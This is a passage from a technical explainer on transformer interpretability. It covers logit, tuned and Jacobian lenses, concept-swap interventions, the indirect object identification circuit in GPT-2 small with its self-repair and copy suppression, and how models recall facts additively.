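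The researchers thought the only way around this was to work out what individual neurons respond to, but they had little success. The main exception was a group of neurons about 5% of the way through the model, which often respond to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. In a February 2023 note, Olah still called MLP layers the paper's biggest weakness, and by then he and his colleagues suspected that superposition was the cause.

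## Reading predictions from the stream before the last layer

Path expansion stops at the MLPs. Methods called lenses instead take the residual stream vector partway through the model, whichever components produced it, and convert it into a ranking of words. They differ in what they substitute for the remaining layers.

### The logit lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the first one in *interpreting GPT* (2020). The logit lens applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the stream entering layer $l$, as if the model ended there. With RMSNorm,

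$$\text{LogitLens}(x_l) = W_U\,\frac{G\,x_l}{\sigma(x_l)}$$

The logit lens gives the logits the model would produce if every later layer's output were zero. It ranks tokens in the same order as the combined direct logit attribution of everything written before layer $l$, because the two differ only by a factor that is the same for every token.

The resulting words need not make sense. nostalgebraist imagines a model that performs the same computation as GPT-2 but has each layer rotate the vector first. The final unembedding would turn that model's middle vectors into nonsense. Real transformers are less likely to behave this way because each layer adds to its input, so a layer that writes nothing leaves the vector as it was. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favours many small changes over one large one. Both make it likely that neighbouring layers use similar directions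 for similar things, but a later layer can still write the same concept in another direction.

The method worked well in the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers. Early layers gave nonsense or words of roughly the right type, and later layers gave increasingly good guesses. The test text was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "an aut", the top guess changed from "oreceptor" to "oregressive". After "model with 175", it changed from "million" to a comma, though the right answer was "billion". By the middle layers, the model's final top guess usually ranked high already.

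GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a lens applied before the first layer returns roughly the input token. After one layer, the input token seemed to have disappeared, and the distribution was already closer to the final prediction than to the input. The embedding is still a term in the sum, so the first layer must have written something that outweighs or cancels it. Readers of the post suggested measuring distance from the input instead, which made the change across the first layer look much smaller. The input token often still ranked in the top few thousand of 50,257 tokens, and sometimes in the top few hundred.

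Applying the lens at one position can't show what the model holds at another. For example, nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text containing "when people say plasma" and, a sentence later, "when people say". The model correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked low in the lens's output until the very last layers. The information was available the whole time at an earlier position, from which an attention head could copy it. nostalgebraist warns that the method shows only some of what is in the activations.

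### Where the logit lens breaks down

In 2021, nostalgebraist found that the logit lens extracted little of use from GPT-Neo, a family of open models. A modified version that kept the model's last layer helped only partly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows an example from the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo in which even this version gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens's top token in more than half the layers was often the input token.

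They also measured the lens's systematic bias. For each layer, they averaged the lens's probabilities over many texts and compared the result with the average of the model's real predictions, using KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. Errors on individual tokens could cancel out in these averages, but in GPT-Neo the averages still differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of a 160-million-parameter model and a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family differed by only 0.0068 bits.

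Belrose and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the logit lens amounts to a zero ablation of all later layers at once, but the average output of those layers may be far from zero. The model may rely on that average as a constant, so removing it gives the unembedding a vector unlike any it normally receives.

Second, the stream's layout changes with depth. For each layer of Pythia 12B, a model built for research, the researchers computed a covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together across many texts. At layer 4, two coordinates with very high variance appeared and dominated the comparison between layers, so the coordinates of this trained model are far from interchangeable. Even after the researchers removed those two, the matrices became steadily less similar as the distance between layers grew. In several models, the last layer also differed sharply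 from the ones before it.

This drift is limited evidence that features change direction, because the covariance would also change if every old feature kept its direction while later layers wrote new features along unused directions. Experiments that translate one layer's vectors into another's coordinates test that claim more directly.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens gives each layer its own translator, a matrix $A_l$ and a constant vector $b_l$, and passes the result to the logit lens:

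$$\text{TunedLens}_l(x_l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l x_l + b_l)$$

The constant replaces the average output of the missing layers, and the matrix corrects for the change of coordinates. The language model itself stays frozen. Training adjusts only the translators, to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}\big(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, p_{\text{lens},l}\big)\right]$$

where $p_{\text{final}}$ is the model's own prediction and $p_{\text{lens},l}$ the lens's prediction at layer $l$. The target is what the model predicts, even when the model is wrong. Each translator starts as the identity, so before training the method is the logit lens. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

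In the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, meaning that it gave the actual next token more probability. It was also much less biased. On BLOOM, it had substantially lower perplexity whether or not the researchers kept the last layer.

Translators also worked on layers they had not been trained on, especially nearby ones. Loss increased more when the two layers' covariance matrices were less similar (the rank correlation between similarity and loss increase was −0.78), which links the drift to worse decoding. Belrose and colleagues then found the directions that most influenced the lens's output and ablated them in the model's residual stream. These directions tended to have an unusually large influence on the model's output too, so the lens was not relying only on incidental patterns.

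Training rewards the translator for using any cue that helps predict the final output, even if the model has not yet computed the answer at that layer. Perplexity can therefore improve because the translator decodes the stream better or because it infers the answer itself.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found the second problem in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a prompt that requires the model to identify Mars before answering "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the layers onwards, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks. In roughly the first third of the model, the trained matrices had almost no effect. When the researchers removed the constant $b_l$, the tuned lens gave nearly the same output as the logit lens, so its advantage at those depths came from a vector that is the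 same for every text.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues replaced the trained map with a measured one. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, which here says how a tiny change in the stream at one place would change the stream at another. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses the average

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\, i,\, k \ge i}\left[\frac{\partial x_{L,k}}{\partial x_{l,i}}\right], \qquad \text{JLens}(x_l) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_l\, x_l)\big)$$

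where $x_{l,i}$ is the stream entering layer $l$ at position $i$, and $k$ runs over that position and all later ones. The average covers 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. In practice, the researchers measured the effect on the stream just before the last layer, because including that layer sometimes made the readings noisier.

Differentiating the unrolled sum from layer $l$ onwards shows what this adds to the logit lens. At a single position,

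$$\frac{\partial x_{L,i}}{\partial x_{l,i}} = I + \sum_{k=l}^{L-1} \frac{\partial (a_k + m_k)}{\partial x_{l,i}}$$

The identity $I$ is the part of the change that stays in the stream untouched, and the logit lens uses only that part. The other terms are the responses of later layers. The logit lens therefore corresponds to a direct effect and the Jacobian to a total effect, though only for very small changes. If later layers always erased a certain direction, their response would cancel the identity term in that direction, so the logit lens would still show the word for it but a Jacobian for that position would not. Jacobians for later positions have no identity term, because only attention carries information from one position to another.

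Gurnee and colleagues average over prompts because a single Jacobian mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with the particular use of that word in one text. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains the Jacobian's advantage over a trained map in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of reviews invited by Anthropic. A regression learns what usually appears at the end when the model is processing a topic such as basketball, including associations that later layers have yet to compute. A derivative measures the effect of a change too small to set off that further processing.

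Nanda attributes much of the J-lens's improvement over the logit lens to its use of later positions. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it may retrieve "basketball" immediately, although that is unlikely to be the next word. The J-lens can find words that might come later as well as likely next words, which are all the logit lens is designed to find. Variants of the J-lens restricted to the current position scored only slightly better than the logit lens, though the original researchers still found them more readable in earlier layers.

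*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face website, compares the logit lens and the J-lens on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the J-lens, "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to 24. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports a larger difference in a model that had to think of a sport without naming it. At layer 42, the J-lens gave that sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens returned fragments of punctuation.

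Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on six types of prompt, each with a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The J-lens recovered these concepts best on all six types, and the tuned lens came last. The J-lens's lead over the logit lens was modest for facts that take two steps to recall and for word associations, and large for the other four types, which included arithmetic and rhyme. But the tuned lens was best at predicting the next token, and the J-lens was worse at this than the logit lens through most of the model. Perplexity, which measures next-token prediction, is therefore a poor way to choose a lens for finding intermediate steps.

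All three lenses were unreliable in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. The researchers don't know whether those layers hold little information that the model could put into words, or hold such information in a form the average Jacobian doesn't capture. In the last few layers, all three lenses converged on the next token.

### A small share of the variance

Each row of $W_U J_l$ is a direction in the stream that corresponds to one token. There are more of these directions than dimensions, so combining them without limit could reconstruct almost any vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time, usually no more than 25, with no negative coefficients. They call the set of vectors these combinations can produce the J-space.

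The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the stream's variance, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain. *J-Space* warns against reading this as 10% of the dimensions or information. Much of the remainder seems to be grammar and bookkeeping.

The researchers built vectors for unspoken intermediate concepts without using the lens, then split each into its J-space part and the rest. The J-space part held only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it for another concept's J-space part changed the answer accordingly in 61% of 90 two-step prompts, compared with 28% for swapping the rest. When the researchers swapped the rest while holding the original concept's J-space coordinates at their normal values, so that later layers couldn't rewrite them, the rate fell from 28% to 6%.

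### Swapping a spider for an ant

The best-known of these interventions uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The experiment replaces this concept as follows:

1. Take the lens directions for "spider" and "ant" at each chosen layer and put them in a two-column matrix $V$.
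2. Find the two coefficients $c = V^{+}x$ with which these directions best reproduce the stream vector $x$. Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, the standard tool for such a fit.
3. Exchange the two coefficients to get $\bar{c}$, and replace $x$ with $x + V(\bar{c} - c)$ at every position.
4. Let the remaining layers run.

The top answer changes to "6". The swap leaves the part of the stream at right angles to both directions unchanged, so something downstream must respond to the swapped part.

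The swap in this example might still insert the answer directly, because the direction for "spider" could contain some of the direction for "8". To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer at different depths. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then recalls how many legs it has.

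The swaps also fail fairly often. On 50 two-step prompts with randomly chosen replacements, they produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. In another test, the same swap had to work for several questions about one concept, such as a country's capital and its language. It succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and failures were most common when the original concept was only weakly present in the stream. Swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 trials, but swaps between numbers never worked. The model may represent small numbers in different directions from the number words, or it may compute with them in some other part of the stream.

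### Replications and objections

Nanda and two colleagues, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They averaged over only 25 prompts, since the original paper had found that 10 were enough to beat the other lenses. Both reading and swapping worked on multilingual prompts, and the lens showed the intended words behind typing errors. Swaps had a weak positive effect on what the model reported having in mind. The rhyme and arithmetic experiments failed, and Nanda thinks the cause may be a weaker model or mistakes in the replication.

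The result on two-step facts is the most relevant to the spider example. In Qwen, swapping the intermediate concept had an effect, but swapping the answer worked better throughout. Nanda suspects that the test facts were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris are linearly related, so swapping one partly swaps the other. A successful swap in Qwen therefore can't yet establish that the model uses the intermediate step. The evidence for Sonnet 4.5 is better because the two swaps took effect at different depths.

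Nanda believes that models keep a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives partial access to it. He expects the J-lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives. It can only name concepts that fit in a single token, so Sonnet's "blackmail" shows up as "black". He sees it mainly as a way to find a model's variables rather than its algorithm. He would use it to suggest hypotheses about a model's behaviour, then test them by other means.

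Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, found a similar gap between reading concepts and changing them in Mamba models, which carry a second, recurrent state from token to token alongside the residual stream. In Mamba-2, a Jacobian lens on the recurrent state recovered intermediate concepts better than one on the residual stream in all six types of task. For arithmetic, the recurrent state lens scored 0.795 and the residual stream lens 0.460, on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet edits along the lens directions often made a model output the inserted concept. For example, replacing Brazil with Mexico in a question about a country's language should produce "Spanish", but the edit can produce "Mexico" instead. So a direction can make a model output a word even if the model doesn't use that direction in its reasoning.

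The average Jacobian is also open to a mathematical objection, because a derivative measures the response to a push in any direction, including directions in which real activations never vary. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) points out that two models can behave identically on all real data but respond differently to those pushes, so their lenses can differ too. It proposes restricting the Jacobian to directions in which real activations vary. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) offers some reassurance about the open models it tested, in which a push along a lens direction had more consistent effects across positions and texts than a push along a random one.

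### Readable words and used words

A lens reading is computed from the whole residual stream at a layer, so it doesn't show which component contributed a word. One could split the reading by component, because $J_l x_l$ is the sum of $J_l c$ over all earlier outputs $c$. But like DLA, this would miss components that affected the prediction only by changing attention patterns, such as the previous-token head in the induction circuit.

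A word that can be read from the stream also doesn't have to affect the output. Late components can cancel what earlier ones wrote, and later layers may not read that word's direction. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish without naming the language. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the text, or say whether the text switched languages. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the first answer to French and the second from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But with the same swap, the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed an inserted French sentence.

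The absence of a word from the J-lens doesn't show that the model lacks the information. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, which requires some record of their length. Yet no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line in the same text, numbers appeared at 20 positions, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

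## Choosing the right name in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced one skill of GPT-2 small back from the output through its attention heads, rather than reading the stream partway through. The skill, which they call indirect object identification, is continuing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". One simple way to solve the task is to list the names so far, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

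They built sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and the right name outranked the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's average probability was only 49%, since words such as "the" or "them" can also come next, but those alternatives don't affect the logit difference. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose the same task partly because GPT-2 small fails on some prompts. It reports 79.7% accuracy, which isn't comparable with the 99.3% for ranking one name above the other.

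### The heads that write the name

*Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the interpretability library TransformerLens, applies direct logit attribution to eight such sentences. Their average logit difference is 3.55. The running total shows no ability to do the task before layer 7, rises steeply at layer 9's attention layer, and then falls. Only a few of the 144 heads have large terms. Head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting both from zero) contributes 2.99, and head 9.6 also contributes a lot. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 have large negative terms. The term for 10.7 multiplies the odds of the wrong name over the right one by about seven.

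Wang and colleagues found nearly the same heads with path patching, which they introduced in this study. To measure how one head affects a chosen receiver, they do the following:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, and store all activations.
2. Run the original sentence again with every attention head frozen at its original output, except the head under test, which gets its output from the altered sentence. Record what now reaches the receiver, which can be the final stream or the query of another head.
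3. Run the original sentence a last time with the recorded value at the receiver, let everything after it respond, and measure the logit difference.

The second step does not freeze the MLPs, so a "direct" effect here includes any effect that passes through an MLP. DLA excludes those effects, but on this task the two methods largely agree about the heads at the end of the circuit.

Heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 clearly raised the logit difference. They attend mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59. To test whether they copy names in general, the researchers passed the stream at many different names through each head's OV matrix and the unembedding. The name itself was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head, so the researchers called these three name mover heads. The two opposing heads, which they called negative name movers,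 attend to the same name but write roughly its negative.

### Tracing the circuit backwards

DLA does little to explain why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John", because it misses heads that only affect where other heads attend. The researchers used path patching to look for heads that affect the name movers' queries, and found four in layers 7 and 8. These heads attend from the end of the sentence to the second "John". When the researchers patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They called the four heads "S-inhibition heads", where S stands for the subject of the sentence.

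The S-inhibition heads could be passing on which name to avoid, or where in the sentence it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated these signals by replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which the repeated name, its first position, or both had changed. A simple formula fits the resulting logit differences well:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

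Each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 when the patched-in name is unrelated. The position signal matters more than the identity signal. Reversing both gave a logit difference of −3.16, which favors "John" almost as strongly as the original difference favored "Mary".

But the S-inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from other heads. Their values trace back to heads that act at the second "John". Some of these attend to the first "John". Others are induction heads, which use previous-token heads to attend to the token after it, as in the two-layer model. Here their output mainly signals that a name has been repeated and where, instead of predicting the next word.

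| Class | Heads | Acts at | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Token after first "John" | Records that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | Signals the repetition and its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | Signals the same by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | End of sentence | Steers name movers away from "John" |
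| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | End of sentence | Copies "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | End of sentence | Writes against "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | Eight heads in layers 9–11 | End of sentence | Mostly copies names, and matters more once the name movers are gone |

The circuit has 26 heads. The researchers kept each head's output only at the positions where the circuit uses it, which left 1.1% of all head-position pairs. They replaced the output of every other pair with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference was still 3.10, or 87% of the original.

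That figure covers attention only, because all MLPs kept running. Removing any single MLP except the first left the model good at the task, but removing all the later MLPs together left it unable to do the task. TransformerLens suggests that the first MLP acts as an extension of the embedding, which later heads read to identify the tokens.

If the circuit detects repeated names, as this account holds, repeating "Mary" as well as "John" should confuse the model. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John gives something away, the logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model preferred "John" 23% of the time. An extra "John" in the same place did no harm. Still, the model was right in most of the passages that repeated both names, where the three-step procedure would have no name left to output, so the procedure is at best an approximation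 of what GPT-2 small does.

Recovering the score is also a weak test of whether a list of heads is complete. A smaller circuit with no negative or backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26 heads did. So the researchers also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether performance dropped equally in both. The 26-head circuit passed this test for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst cases, they found sets whose removal left the two scores up to 3.09 apart, so the model has other ways of doing the task that the circuit doesn't include.

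### What happens without the name movers

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads when they removed all three name movers at once to check for copies they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) counts this as the first discovery of self-repair.

In the TransformerLens tutorial, DLA attributes 2.99 of the 3.55 logit difference to head 9.9, so removing the head should lower the difference to 0.57. Setting the head's output at the last position to zero lowers it only to 2.92, because changes elsewhere in the model offset almost four fifths of the expected loss. The contribution of negative head 10.7 rises by about 1, because it pushes against the right name less, and that of backup head 10.10 rises by about 0.8. Several smaller changes account for the rest.

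The final normalisation explains very little of this. Without head 9.9, the last vector is slightly shorter, so normalisation scales up every remaining contribution by about 4%. That adds roughly 0.02 to the remaining total of 0.57.

The tutorial's drop of 18% for one head and the original study's 5% for three are not directly comparable, because the tutorial replaced head outputs with zeros and tested eight sentences, while Wang and colleagues replaced them with averages and tested a much larger sample. In both cases, ablation alone would suggest that the name movers hardly matter, although they wrote most of the answer in the intact run. DLA correctly identifies that contribution but greatly overestimates how much the model would lose without these heads.

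Four of the eight backup heads already behave much like name movers in the intact model. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both, and the last two mainly follow "John". Wang and colleagues chose the eight by an arbitrary cut-off on their effect after the removal, and found that the exact choice made little difference to the circuit's behaviour.

They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so could train the rest to compensate. But McGrath and colleagues later found similar compensation in a larger model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

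### Why two heads oppose the right answer

Head 10.7 lowers the right name because of a more general behaviour. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied the head on ordinary web text and found that when earlier layers predict a word already in the text, it attends back to that word and lowers its score. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favour repeating "love", and the head's suppression of that word leaves more probability for "war". In the name task, the name movers favour "Mary", which is already in the sentence, so the head lowers it too, though not enough to change the model's top prediction.

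The head's weights fit this account. For each token in the vocabulary, McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would write if it attended only to that token. In 84.7% of cases, the token was among the ten whose logits fell most. They then used each token's unembedding vector as the input to the head's query, to imitate a residual stream that strongly predicts that token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the head's highest attention score went to the same token.

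To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they removed everything else it does. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the logit lens ranked as most strongly predicted. From each of these, they kept only the part that lowered the token's own logit. They then compared the damage with that from replacing the head's whole direct effect by its average:

$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{only suppression}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{average}}}$$

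Here $\overline{D}$ is the average KL divergence from the model's normal predictions. The result was 76.9%. High scores on this measure are fairly easy to get, since keeping just the chosen tokens or just the lowered logits also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads. Measured by the absolute change in loss instead, copy suppression explained only 45%. However, the combined test gave a higher share for head 10.7 than for any other head in the last three layers.

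Copy suppression also accounts for part of the self-repair. When the name movers are ablated, the stream predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads suppress it less. They behave like the neuron in the two-number example that wrote against token A only in response to head 1. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers, the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair. Most of the remainder came from backup heads, which attend less to a name when the name movers have copied it and more when they haven't, and which raise the logit of the name they attend to.

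When McDougall and colleagues changed only the direction for "Mary" in the queries of the backup heads, it had little effect on those heads. Something else that the name movers write to the stream must control them, and it partly controls the negative heads too. The researchers don't know what it is.

The researchers also don't know why models develop negative heads. These heads may keep the model from being overconfident. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 turned GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident, but that could be a side effect.

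### Narrow channels between the heads

Path patching shows that the S-inhibition heads influence the name movers, but not which part of a 768-dimensional stream carries the message. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for it in the weights. The composition score, which measures the size of virtual weights between two heads, was too noisy: pairs of heads known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. They therefore used a singular value decomposition to split each head's OV matrix into 64 simple pieces:

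$$W_{OV} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} s_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each piece reads the stream along one direction $v_i$ and writes along one direction $u_i$, with strength $s_i$. When the pieces were scored separately, one or two in each S-inhibition head stood out. In head 8.6, one piece connected to name mover 9.9 far more strongly than the other 63. Deleting the highest-scoring piece from a single head generally reduced the name mover's preference for "Mary" over the first "John" by 7–14%, but deleting the one in head 7.3 had little effect.

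Merullo and colleagues then set a head's output to different points along such a direction. At one end, the name mover avoided the first name in the sentence, and at the other end it avoided the second, regardless of which names they were. This agrees with the strong position signal Wang and colleagues had found. Duplicate-token head 3.0 passes information to the S-inhibition heads through two dimensions. Merullo and colleagues did not find a similarly narrow channel between previous-token heads and induction heads.

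Edits to a small subspace can mislead because they may change the output by a route the model doesn't normally use. Merullo and colleagues addressed this by swapping the inhibition signals between nearly identical sentences. The swap reduced the logit difference by 97.5% and changed the answer to the other name in 35% of cases. The corresponding figures were −8% and 0% for an earlier study's baseline, and 111.5% and 45% for a direction optimised for the task. The channels therefore seem to carry most of the signal that decides between the names, although a swap often fails to reverse the final answer.

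The same heads are active in a second task, in which the prompt names several objects and then repeats all but one, and the model must supply the missing one. With this longer list, a single direction could steer head 9.9 only to the first or the last object. Three directions together gave a space in which different regions selected different objects. These regions shrank as the list grew and began to break up at around nine or ten objects.

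Moving the stream to the region for the right object raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy rose to about 51%, roughly the same as the unedited model's accuracy with four. The researchers had to know the position of the right answer to choose the region, so the edit is not a practical way to improve the model. But it shows that the later heads can use the space better than the model's own S-inhibition heads do.

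### The same choice with two heads

A much simpler model can do the task itself. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on a version without ordinary language. Each sequence has two different names, a repeat of one of them, and a marker after which the model must give the name that was not repeated. There are six names, the residual stream has eight dimensions, and the models have no MLPs or normalisation.

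With one layer and one head, the model gave each of the two names a probability of about one half. With two heads and the same number of parameters, it was always right. The first head writes roughly the sum of the two names' directions, and the second writes roughly the right name minus the wrong one. If $c$ and $w$ stand for the right and wrong names, the stream adds these outputs up to

$$(c + w) + (c - w) = 2c$$

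The wrong name cancels out, although the real outputs are less tidy because the second head also writes some of the sum. In the ideal case, DLA on the logit difference would give the first head no credit, because that head raises both names equally. But it still helps the right name compete with the four names that aren't in the sequence.

Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be more complicated because those models learn many other tasks. The comparison is loose, though, because the tiny model saw all 60 possible sequences in training, always in the same format. The tiny model's layout also mattered. When it had two layers of one head each, it learned a solution in which the second head depends on the first, as the name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small. Removing the first head's output from the second head's query reduced accuracy by almost 100%, and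 removing it from the value reduced accuracy by about 93%.

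## Recalling a fact from many partial contributions

In the name task, GPT-2 small only had to copy a word from the prompt. A model that completes "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" with "Italy" can't copy the answer, because the prompt doesn't contain it. The link between the building and the country has to come from the weights, and the MLPs supply much of it. The analysis of the name circuit left the MLPs running but didn't explain what they do.

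In papers from 2021 and 2022, Mor Geva and colleagues treated an MLP neuron as a kind of memory. The neuron's input weights determine which contexts make it fire, and its fixed output vector is the stored content. Multiplying that vector by the unembedding gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the neuron promotes the highest-scoring tokens when it fires. Researchers also add vectors to the stream themselves, called steering vectors, to change a model's behaviour. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as a steering vector that the context activates.

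The promoted tokens show only a neuron's direct effect, and some of the MLPs that matter most for recall act indirectly. Meng and colleagues had earlier found that early MLPs retrieve many facts about a subject at once and add them to the stream at the subject's last token. The model processes text from left to right, so its computation at "Colosseum" can't depend on whether the building's country, city or age will be needed later. Attention heads later have to extract the relevant fact, and DLA then attributes the effect to those heads rather than to the early MLPs that retrieved it.

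### Four sources for one answer

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied how a fact gets from the subject to the prediction, mainly in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They wrote their own facts, each with a subject, a relation and an answer, such as "Kobe Bryant", "plays the sport of" and "basketball". They kept only the prompts for which the right answer was among the model's top ten tokens, and it usually ranked first, so the results describe successful recall. They found similar mechanisms in brief checks of GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other sizes of Pythia.

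For each prompt they also tracked two sets of wrong answers. The first contains other attributes of the subject, such as "Rome" for the Colosseum, and the second contains answers that would fit the relation for a different subject, such as "Spain". Only the right answer fits both the subject and the relation.

Ordinary direct logit attribution gives each head one number per token. But a head's output is already a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so the attribution splits by position too:

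$$\text{DLA}(h, t) = \sum_{j \le i} \frac{a_{ij}\; u_t \cdot G\, W_O W_V\, \tilde{x}_j}{\sigma(x_L)}$$

Chughtai and colleagues added up these terms separately for the subject's tokens and the relation's tokens. They called a head a subject head if its average attribution from the subject was more than ten times that from the relation, a relation head if the reverse was true, and a mixed head otherwise.

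Subject heads extract facts about the subject regardless of the question. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still promotes "basketball". Some are very specialised, such as head 22.17, which extracts basketball but no other sport. Head 17.2 is broader and extracts a country along with its currency and cities. Relation heads promote many possible answers to the question, mostly whatever the subject is. For prompts about capitals, they favour nearly the same cities for every country. Patching the top few relation heads didn't lower performance on average, which the researchers take as evidence that these heads don't depend on the subject. Compensation by other components, as in the name task, could give the same result. Preliminary results suggest that relation heads in larger models do depend somewhat on the subject.

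Mixed heads do both jobs at once. The MLPs are the fourth source, and part of what they do is promote many answers that suit the relation. For the Colosseum prompt, the pattern looks like this, with invented numbers:

| Source | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Relation head | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Mixed head, from "Colosseum" | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed head, from "country of" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
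| MLPs | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 8 | 4 | 5 |

On its own, the subject head would give Rome the highest logit, and the relation head would give Spain the highest. Italy has the highest total because every source adds to its logit, while only some of them add to each wrong answer's. The softmax then widens the lead. If these were the only three tokens, Italy would have a probability of about 94%.

Every transformer's logits are a sum of contributions from its components, so finding such a sum doesn't show how the model recalls a fact. Chughtai and colleagues call a computation additive only if several components independently raise the right answer, favour noticeably different sets of tokens, and favour the right answer more clearly together than separately. The evidence that models recall facts this way is that wrong answers matching only the subject or only the relation rank high in the output,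 as expected if some heads ignore the relation and others ignore the subject.

The ranking of components also depends heavily on which answers are compared. In the table, the relation head contributes −1 to the logit difference between Italy and Spain, and the MLPs contribute nothing. The relation head contributes 2 to the difference between Italy and Rome, as much as the two parts of the mixed head together and more than the subject head or the MLPs. Chughtai and colleagues avoid this dependence by subtracting only the average logit over the vocabulary, so a component gets credit for promoting countries in general. They point out that the logit difference in the name task hid a similar step, since it measured how GPT-2 small chose between two names but not how it came to predict a name at all.

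The split by position shows where a head picked up information, which can differ from where that information started. By the time a mixed head reads "country of", earlier heads may have copied information about the Colosseum there. The researchers found signs of this, since the relation's tokens often favoured the right answer over other countries, but they didn't study it rigorously. They expect the problem to grow with the length of the prompt.

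### Many ways to split a vector

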